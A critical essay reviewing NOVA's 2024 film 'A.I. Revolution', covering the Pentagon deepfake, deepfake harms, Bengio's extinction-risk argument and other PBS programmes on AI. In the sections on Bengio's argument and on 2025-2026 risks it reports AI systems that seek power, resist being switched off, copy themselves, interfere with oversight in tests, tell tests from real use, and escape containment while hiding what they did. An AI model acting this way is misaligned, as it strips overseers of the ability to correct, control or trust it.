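O'Brien's main example of real damage is a picture from 22 May 2023 that seemed to show an explosion at the Pentagon. A news anchor in the film reports that the Dow Jones index is down about 200 points. A speaker unnamed in NOVA's transcript, probably Farid, then says the stock market "dropped a half a trillion dollars from a single fake image".

News reports from the time describe a much smaller fall. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3% and quickly rebounded. The dip lasted ten minutes, according to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023). The Dow fell about 80 points, according to The Express Tribune's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023), and the S&P 500 was back above its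 previous close by 10:11 that morning. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth roughly $35 trillion, so a 0.3% fall comes to about $100 billion.

The larger figure may come from a tweet by a financial newsletter, the Kobeissi Letter, which PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) reproduces. The newsletter wrote that the index had fallen 30 points, causing a "$500 billion market cap swing", and then rebounded. Thirty points was about 0.7% of the index, or $250 billion, so the $500 billion figure makes sense only if it counts both the fall and the recovery. The film presents the swing as a drop and omits the recovery.

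O'Brien also calls the picture "A.I.-generated" without qualification. It probably was, since a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat noticed that a fence melted into the crowd barriers, but nobody had traced the picture to its maker. The fake was fairly crude, but it spread because the Russian state network RT, the financial site ZeroHedge and a paid-for "verified" account called Bloomberg Feed passed it on to large audiences. O'Brien mentions only the false Bloomberg account. A competent forger could have made the same picture in Photoshop, so the episode illustrates the effects of Twitter's decision to sell verification badges at least as much as those of AI.

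### Deepfakes since the broadcast

Farid's prediction of more misuse has come true, but much of the harm is private. The best overview is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes criminals who clone the voices of executives or relatives to trick people into sending money, sometimes millions of dollars. It also cites an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had made fake intimate images of them. Most of the victims are women and girls, and some are schoolchildren whose classmates used "nudify" apps.

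O'Brien mentions neither fraud nor sexual deepfakes. Leaving out sexual deepfakes is a serious omission because the problem was already well known. Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread widely on social media two months before the broadcast.

Evidence for the political danger is weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated, and that getting a fake in front of people often costs more than making it. But Farid was right that people can't rely on their eyes and ears. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, warning labels raised the share of people who recognised AI-made videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Detection software does about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on researchers' usual test sets.

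### The passage on extinction risk

O'Brien introduces Bengio as a pioneer who hadn't thought much about science-fiction dystopias while he was building the technology. "The more I thought about it," Bengio says, "the more concerned I got." O'Brien reads out the one-sentence statement that Bengio and other AI experts signed in May 2023. They called for the "risk of extinction from A.I." to be treated as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also signed the statement.

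The only challenge, which comes next, is whether we can just pull the plug. Bengio agrees that this is the safest course, "before it gets so powerful that it prevents us from pulling the plug". The film cuts to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, refusing to open the pod bay doors. O'Brien remarks that it may be some time before computers can act like "movie supervillains" and moves on.

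The film should have spent more time on Bengio's change of mind. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on AI risk and understanding the danger intellectually, but still believing that AI research was on a good path. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 impressed him further. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Viewers hear earlier in the film that ChatGPT surprised him, but O'Brien doesn't connect this with Bengio's fear of extinction.

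### Bengio's argument

Bengio set out his reasoning in May 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, and added to it a month later in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Brains are biological machines, so people can in principle build a machine that is as intelligent as a human.
2. A computer that learned as well as a human would overtake us, because it could read the whole internet, copy itself and pool what all the copies had learned.
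3. Engineers already train programs to pursue goals through reinforcement learning. They could therefore build a superintelligent system that acts on its own.
4. Such a system would be dangerous unless its goals reliably protected people, and nobody knows how to guarantee this. It wouldn't need to hate anyone. Most goals are easier to achieve with more power and without interruption, so a system may seek power and its own survival as steps towards some other goal. Bengio imagines an AI that, when asked to fix climate change, designs a virus to kill much of humanity.
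5. Someone might build one on purpose, or companies and armies might do so by accident while competing to make their systems more capable and independent.
6. Switching it off might fail because it had gained power quickly or unnoticed, had copied itself elsewhere, or ran services that people depended on.

In the FAQ, Bengio turns this into a calculation that readers can do for themselves. Let A be the event that a midsize company can afford to build superhuman AI within ten years. Let B be that someone gives such a system a catastrophic goal, C that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned by mistake, and D that existing defences protect us anyway. The risk is approximately

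P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

With made-up values of 50%, 20%, 50% and 80%, the result is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%. If the defences work 98% of the time rather than 80%, the result falls to 0.6%. The formula treats B and C as independent, which they probably aren't, but it shows how strongly the result depends on D.

This is also the easiest point on which to disagree with Bengio, because by the time anyone can build a rogue AI, everyone else may have powerful AI to stop it. He accepts that this would help, but replies that the defenders' systems would also have to be safe, and that one laboratory might suddenly pull far ahead of the others.

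The film includes parts of steps 2 and 6, since Bengio mentions systems "stronger than humans in many areas" and pulling the plug. It leaves out steps 3 and 4, which explain why a computer would resist at all. Without them, viewers have only HAL and the Terminator, which O'Brien describes as "a malevolent neural network hellbent on exterminating humanity", though Bengio's argument doesn't require malevolence.

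### Severe risks in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet escape human control, though the relevant abilities were improving. Some models had already interfered with human oversight in laboratory tests. Their evidence ended before December 2025, and Bengio's tone has since become much more urgent. In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and tried to hide what they had done. He called the dangers "real and imminent". According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he now also runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI with CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments.

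People inside the industry say similar things. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Anthropic, a leading AI company, acknowledges existential risks in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (November 2026). In his UN speech, Bengio also welcomed calls by the Secretary-General and many national leaders for control of the most advanced AI. These statements don't prove that extinction is likely, but they make the comparison with film villains seem dated.

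### Other dangers and regulation

After a reference to HAL, O'Brien lists "near-term dangers already emerging". He says AI can spread bias and hate, replace workers and help terrorists make biological weapons, and that its systems are "all but impossible to audit". Daniela Rus adds that nobody really understands how these systems reach their decisions, so developers should test them more carefully before release.

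Several of these dangers have become more pressing. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Testing has also become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, while others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

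On regulation, O'Brien says that America and Europe have begun to plan for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but he names no law. He could have mentioned President Biden's executive order of October 2023, whose title contains those words, or the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament had passed two weeks before the broadcast. Bengio says competition between companies and countries makes it "hard to stop that train", but governments should be doing so. Suleyman concedes that guardrails will slow things down, but he thinks it makes sense to start the conversation now because the risks are "uncertain and potentially enormous".

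Bengio wants governments to restrain the industry, while Suleyman, who was about to join Microsoft, wants a discussion. The film makes them sound as if they agree, and O'Brien doesn't ask either of them for a specific rule. Bengio had already suggested one in his May 2023 essay, a ban on autonomous AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Bengio now wants governments to license advanced AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and to require liability insurance. He also rejects the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, saying the race results from their own choices.

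### Does O'Brien ask the questions he wanted?

O'Brien was blunter in interviews than in the film. He complained to Salon that other media feature a credible technologist who believes in an "existential threat" and "then nobody will actually interrogate that". He said a few follow-up questions would show how speculative the claim is. The complaint is unfair to some other journalists. In an interview from WNYC Studios, David Remnick asked Bengio to describe in specific terms the scenario he feared. Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence "Godfathers" Call for Regulation* included Bengio in a discussion that also covered rights groups' warnings about present harms. The Hub interviewed Bengio and three other scientists, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, before a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI research poses an existential threat.

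O'Brien is less dismissive than that complaint suggests. He told Hautzinger that people have to listen to Bengio, but that Bengio is "so far ahead of us" that nobody should expect his fears to come true tomorrow. O'Brien also worries about machines that won't follow human instructions, and joked that humanity is "cooked" whether it develops AI or not, since it may need AI to deal with climate change.

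Alexander Amini and Petrina Kamya, who joined O'Brien at the press event, worried that rules based on fear would slow life-saving research. Amini accepted that AI has "very big negatives" but pointed to problems such as cancer that people can't yet solve. Their concern is reasonable, though both have a commercial interest in light regulation. It applies less to Bengio's proposals, which target powerful general systems that act on their own. He calls specialised systems "much safer by nature" in the FAQ, and most of the medical tools in the film are specialised.

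There is a good case for concentrating on present harms. In early 2024 people were already making deepfakes, and Farid could demonstrate one on camera, which could make viewers more careful. Extinction depended on machines that didn't exist. Even Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) defines risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability and objects that "AI" is too vague a hazard for this formula. He adds that more mundane losses are much more likely.

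The argument for taking catastrophic risks seriously now is that a very large loss can matter even when it is unlikely, and that governments need years to prepare for it. In the FAQ, Bengio responds to the charge that these risks distract from present harms by asking whether we should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He also thinks that audits, testing and oversight would help with both bias and catastrophe, so people needn't choose between the two concerns.

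O'Brien was sensible to put deepfakes first for a general audience in 2024. He handled extinction risk poorly, mainly because he didn't do what he asked of other journalists. He asked Bengio one question, followed it with a film clip, and interviewed no scientist who disagreed with Bengio about extinction. If he had asked why a computer would try to stop anyone from switching it off, viewers could have heard the central step of the argument and judged how speculative it was.

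## How was the film received, and how does it compare with other PBS programmes on AI?

Few critics reviewed *A.I. Revolution* at any length. Those who did recommended it as an introduction but disagreed on whether O'Brien gives the dangers enough time.

### Reviews and previews

MediaPost's *On 'Nova,' The Science And Ramifications Of AI*, published just before the broadcast, recommends the film to anyone who wants to understand the science. Viewers who want an hour on the harms "will not be as satisfied", because O'Brien turns to the dangers only in roughly the last 15 minutes. The estimate is about right, since the segments on dangers take up a quarter of the film's words. The reviewer excuses the imbalance because NOVA is a science show. That defence doesn't quite work, since why a computer might resist being switched off is also a scientific question.

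The reviewer came away thinking that AI systems "come pretty close to mirroring the function of human brains", an impression that O'Brien's comparison with the brain invites. The review gives several paragraphs to deepfakes and none to Bengio or extinction. It also wrongly credits "one historian" with two remarks about faked pictures. O'Brien says in his narration that dictators had photographs doctored, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist, makes the remark about lower barriers to faking.

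Melanie McFarland of Salon was warmer. She called the film an "entry-level course" and thought that O'Brien treated people's fears responsibly, separating "dark fantasy from reality". This is generous, since O'Brien gives no reason for treating extinction as fantasy. McFarland also disclosed that Salon's unionised staff belong to the Writers Guild of America East, part of a movement that had just fought the studios over AI. O'Brien's film includes no disclosure of this kind.

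Her article is part review and part interview. She spoke to O'Brien, Alexander Amini and Petrina Kamya in February 2024 at the television critics' press tour in Pasadena, California. PBS's panel for the film consisted of those three and the executive producer, Julia Cort, so critics at the event met two researchers with AI companies to promote, but neither Farid nor Bengio. Hautzinger's article is a preview based on a conversation with O'Brien, so it is better evidence of his aims than of whether he achieved them.

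Library Journal's *Real-life AI, Legendary Coin-Op Games, and Great Grizzlies* called the film a "well-rounded, no-frills overview" and found O'Brien's own story the most interesting part. MediaPost's reviewer also singled out the artificial arm. A staff member at Haverhill's public library recommended the film as "a great place to start".

No ratings, view counts or viewer surveys for the episode have been found, so the size of its audience and most viewers' opinions of it are unknown.

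### What O'Brien cut from Arthur C. Clarke

Early in the film, O'Brien calls the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke "prescient" and plays a clip of him from *The Mind Machines*, NOVA's 1978 film on AI. McFarland noticed that the clip leaves out the sentence just before it, in which, by her account, Clarke said that people were "training our own successors".

Clarke's word was probably "creating" rather than "training". The captions to NOVA's *Sir Arthur C. Clarke's Vision of the Computer-Dominated Future*, a 99-second extract from the interview, have "creating", as does Open Culture's *Sci-Fi Writer Arthur C. Clarke Predicted the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The difference is small, but "training" now has a technical meaning in AI, which makes Clarke sound more prophetic than he was.

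McFarland accepts that the omission doesn't fundamentally change Clarke's meaning, but she thinks it "clarifies the intent" of a film meant to calm viewers. The evidence for this is weak. The word "successors" in the omitted line does suggest that machines will replace us, and the line would have given the history a darker start. But O'Brien kept the sentence in which Clarke imagines machines that "outpace their creators" and become more intelligent than us, which is unlikely to calm anyone. NOVA also put the longer extract online.

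A second cut, which McFarland doesn't mention, is more misleading. In 1978, Clarke called the computers of his day "high-speed morons", but said that some could already learn and that people would one day design systems that "can go on improving themselves". He expected machines that could overtake their makers only "at that stage". The 2024 edit removes the middle of this argument and joins "Nevertheless" directly to "we have the possibility". As a result, Clarke seems to go from morons to superhuman machines without giving a reason, and his forecast about a later stage sounds like a remark about 1978.

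The missing idea is now usually called recursive self-improvement. If a system is good enough at designing AI, it can build a better system, which can then build an even better one. This is one of the main reasons some researchers think AI could overtake people quickly, and it would have prepared viewers for Bengio. O'Brien probably made the cut to save time, but it removed only 27 words.

### Awards and later use

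NOVA received one nomination at the News and Documentary Emmys for 2024, according to PBS (2025). It was for "Hunt for the Oldest DNA", which won the award for science and technology documentary (TheWrap, *MSNBC's 'The Sing Sing Chronicles' Takes Top Prize*). The season had at least 18 episodes, so we can infer very little about O'Brien's film from its lack of a nomination.

*When Machines Prescribe*, a short NOVA documentary, won a 2025 AAAS Kavli Gold Award for science journalism. Chris Schmidt, an executive producer of *A.I. Revolution*, was one of the four winners. The short investigates medical algorithms that use a patient's race in decisions about care. Such algorithms need not involve AI, but the whole film is about a kind of harm that O'Brien covers in a few words about bias.

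Institutions whose work appears in *A.I. Revolution* soon used it for publicity. A month after the broadcast, Massachusetts General Hospital published an article that closely retold the film's story of Regina Barzilay, from her work on dead languages to her friend's lung cancer, and borrowed O'Brien's phrase "quietly revolutionizing medicine". The hospital was citing a film about its own research, so the article adds no independent evidence that the cancer models work. The MIT Jameel Clinic, a centre for AI in health care where Barzilay has a leading role, posted GBH's publicity, which included the inflated claim of "over 85% accuracy" and a mistaken description of Barzilay as working at Mass General instead of MIT.

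The film has also remained available as an introduction to AI. The University of Pennsylvania's library offers it through a streaming service, and a library blog promoted it in *Feature Stream* (2025). TIME for Kids' *Check It Out* recommends it to young readers along with an earlier NOVA film, "Smartest Machine on Earth". Students can easily find the film, but these listings don't show whether teachers have used it in class.

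In October 2026, the Seattle station Cascade PBS still included the whole film in its online collection *Curious about Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), along with separate clips on the birth of AI, language models and deepfakes. The choice of clips makes sense because explanations of basic methods go out of date more slowly than accounts of what AI can do. For more recent warnings, the station added items such as a PBS News interview with the AI researcher Jacob Coxon. NOVA's film is free to watch on the PBS SoCal website until 25 April 2027, when the site will restrict it to users of Passport, a streaming benefit for donors.

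### Other public-television programmes on AI

Framing, the choice of what to show, in what order, at what length and in whose voice, guides how viewers judge a subject. Other public-television producers have framed AI quite differently from O'Brien. The closest comparisons are *The Mind Machines*; FRONTLINE's *In the Age of AI* (2019); *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered on PBS's independent documentary series Independent Lens on 14 September 2026; and GBH's *Full Interview*, a podcast interview with Daniela Rus.

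| Programme | Subject | Main voices | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Mind Machines*, 1978 | Whether computers can think | AI researchers and Clarke | For Clarke, machines that overtake people and take over routine work |
| *In the Age of AI*, 2019 | AI as economic and political power | Investors, founders, scholars, workers and activists | Job losses, surveillance and rivalry with China |
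| *A.I. Revolution*, 2024 | How AI works and what it can do | Scientists and company founders | Deepfakes |
| *Ghost in the Machine*, 2026 | The history and human cost of AI | Critical scholars, writers and data workers | Bias, exploitation and environmental damage |
| Podcast with Rus | How AI works and where it is going | Rus | None in GBH's summary |

NOVA's two films are surprisingly alike, though they were made 46 years apart. According to Open Culture, the 1978 film, *The Mind Machines*, shows a computer chess tournament, a program that imitates a therapist, a medical-diagnosis assistant and a planned Mars rover. O'Brien's film shows a Go match, a chatbot, cancer prediction and a self-driving car. The older film also compares human thought with the workings of a computer, according to the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry.

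The 1978 interviewees included John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the field's founders, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the therapist program ELIZA. Weizenbaum had already argued in a book that people should not let computers make certain decisions, however capable the machines became. In O'Brien's film, Farid warns about misuse and Bengio about more powerful systems, but no interviewee asks whether people should want the applications the film shows. In 1978, Clarke also wondered what would happen to people who could do only routine work, and what they would live for. O'Brien covers jobs with only a phrase and a shot of strikers.

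FRONTLINE's film gives much more time to people who might lose from AI, and at 114 minutes it is more than twice as long as O'Brien's. In Saginaw, Michigan, the union president Harry Cripps describes a car-parts factory that had about 7,500 union workers in the 1970s and would now have about 700. Hope Cumbee, whose husband drives a truck, explains how $150,000 in takings came down to an income of about $22,000. She then learns that the company Embark is already testing self-driving trucks on real deliveries.

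They are weaker, however, as evidence about AI. Older kinds of automation emptied Cripps's factory, and much of the case about AI rests on forecasts. The investor Kai-Fu Lee expects AI to threaten about half of all jobs within 15 years. The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a similar share, 47%, but they were counting jobs that machines could potentially do at some unspecified time, and they warned that they couldn't predict how many would disappear. Embark's chief executive expected trucks with nobody inside in "less than half a decade", but the company had shut down its trucking venture by 2023. O'Brien is right that journalists should question speculation about extinction, and they should also question speculation about work.

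FRONTLINE's film is more open about its experts' financial interests than O'Brien's is. The narrator tells viewers that Lee makes a great deal of money from AI and that he invested early in Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company that the US government had blacklisted. Lee says he has reduced his stake. This lets viewers judge his careful answer about government surveillance. O'Brien's viewers hear nothing comparable about Rus and Amini's company, though GBH's notes to the 69-minute podcast do identify Rus as a co-founder of Liquid AI. That disclosure is useful, but a second guest with no stake in small models would have helped more.

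Barzilay, Constance Lehman and Bengio appear in both the 2019 and 2024 films. FRONTLINE's *How an AI Scientist Turned Her Breast Cancer Diagnosis Into a Tool* (2019) had already shown public-television viewers the story of Barzilay's illness and her work with Lehman, which O'Brien's film retells. In the 2019 film, Lehman also describes another use of their methods, in which software helped identify patients with a certain kind of high-risk breast lesion who could safely avoid surgery. She explains that only about 10% of patients who had surgery for these lesions turned out to have cancer.

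Bengio's warnings changed more between the two films. In 2019, he feared the people who would control AI. "The AIs are tools," he said in the announcement by FRONTLINE (2019), and democracy would be in danger if the interests of the tools' owners went against it. In the 2019 film, Lee called it a myth that people would wake up one day enslaved by AI. By 2024, after ChatGPT had changed his mind about the pace of progress, Bengio told O'Brien that machines might stop us from turning them off. The films present different dangers partly because their makers did the interviews at different times.

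They also reflect what the makers chose to pursue. FRONTLINE's directors, David Fanning and Neil Docherty, follow Alastair Mactaggart's campaign for a privacy law in California, which the state senate passed by 36 votes to 0. Mactaggart explains that the law gives residents the right to find out what a company has collected about them and to stop the company from selling it. The film also shows how companies opposed the law, whereas O'Brien discusses regulation without naming a law. There is also clearer evidence that FRONTLINE's film has been used in education. The US State Department's American Spaces programme has a discussion guide that matches it, with questions about work, surveillance and the game of Go, and AI4K12, a project for teaching AI in schools, lists it for high-school students and older.

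*Ghost in the Machine* is the furthest from O'Brien's approach. Its director, Valerie Veatch, credits 38 speakers, none of whom appears in O'Brien's film. Many of them, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, are prominent critics of the AI industry. Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *'Ghost in the Machine' explores AI's roots in eugenics*, describe the film's subjects as AI's origins in the eugenics movement and the human toll of powering AI today. The eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson did develop the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which machine learning still draws on. But only tests of a particular cancer model can show whether it works and treats patients fairly, whatever the origins of its methods.

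The part about workers fills a more obvious gap in NOVA's film. Independent Lens lists two Kenyans among the speakers, Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, who labelled violent and sexual text to help OpenAI keep such material out of ChatGPT. O'Brien says that ChatGPT learned from books, articles and websites, but his film doesn't feature anyone who did this labelling.
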